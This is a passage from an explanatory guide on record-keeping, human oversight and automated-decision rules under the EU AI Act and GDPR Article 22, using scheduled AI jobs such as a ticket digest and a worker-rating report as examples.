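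The owner of the ticket digest should decide in advance who tells whom about an error. If a count was wrong, the owner posts a correction in the same channel within an hour of finding out, and contacts anyone outside the team whom the error affected. The owner shouldn't wait to find the full cause, since the people who relied on the number first need to know that it was wrong.

### When a workflow is high-risk under the EU AI Act

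In the EU, the AI Act also requires records and oversight for some workflows, mainly those that count as "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk, including monitoring and evaluating the performance and behaviour of people at work. The National Law Review notes that the list also covers areas such as education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

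An ordinary internal digest usually falls outside these duties. The ticket digest, for example, counts tickets and doesn't assess anyone. But if the head of support had a column added showing how many tickets each support worker closed, the job would help to monitor workers' performance and could become high-risk, even though the model, schedule and channel stayed the same.

Article 6 exempts some systems on the list if they don't pose a significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to profiling, the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as performance at work. A weekly ranking of support workers would almost certainly be profiling, but it is less clear whether a bare count of closed tickets would be. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on this classification, so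 an employer should check them before adding the column.

Critical infrastructure has a similar boundary. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states that a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used only for efficiency or convenience. A daily summary of a water company's maintenance costs would not be a safety component, but a job that has to warn of contamination would be.

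### What Articles 12, 14 and 26 require

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Suppose an employer has a weekly report that rates its support workers.

| Article | Main duty falls on | Requirement | For the weekly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime | The logs identify the run behind each rating |
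| 14 | Provider | People can understand, override and stop the system | A manager can reject a rating, and a deputy can halt the job |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent people oversee the system, and the deployer monitors it and keeps the logs | The employer names a reviewer and keeps the logs for at least six months |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The run record described above would probably meet much of this requirement, but Article 12 doesn't list the fields to log for a job like this, and the Act doesn't specify any particular record as sufficient.

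Article 14 doesn't ban unattended runs, but it requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with measures that match the risk and the system's autonomy. They must be able to detect anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Sending the ratings straight to payroll at 3 a.m. would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. It would be much easier to defend a workflow that holds the ratings for review by a manager with the time and authority to change them.

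Article 26 has the most practical detail. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the people who oversee the system need competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data is relevant and representative. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must report serious incidents immediately. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using the system.

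The six-month minimum for keeping logs applies only to those under the deployer's control. If the job runs on a provider's servers, the employer should find out before the first run which logs it can export.

Under Article 25, an employer that gives a general-purpose assistant a high-risk purpose also takes on the provider's duties for that system. A manager could do this by typing a prompt into a scheduling tool. Under the July amendment, the original provider must then share information such as known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An owner should therefore read the product's terms before scheduling any job that rates people.

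### Which date applies

The July amendment postponed Articles 12, 14 and 26 but did not otherwise change them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, so this is the date for the report on support workers. The articles apply to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use before the relevant date come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The amendment doesn't specify whether a new model from the provider counts as a significant change in the design of a recurring job. An employer that wants to rely on the exemption will at least need a record of how the job was set up on 2 December 2027 and of every change since.

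### Decisions made without a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The ticket digest makes no decisions about people, but a nightly job that rejects credit applications does, as does one that cancels the shifts of workers with low ratings.

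Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The company therefore needs someone who can reopen a decision made when no one was present, and a record of how the job reached it.

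A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a person clicks "approve". European data protection authorities say the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a scheduled report that only ranks people could fall under Article 22 if managers nearly always follow the ranking. The employer would have to record how often managers change a result to find out whether they do.
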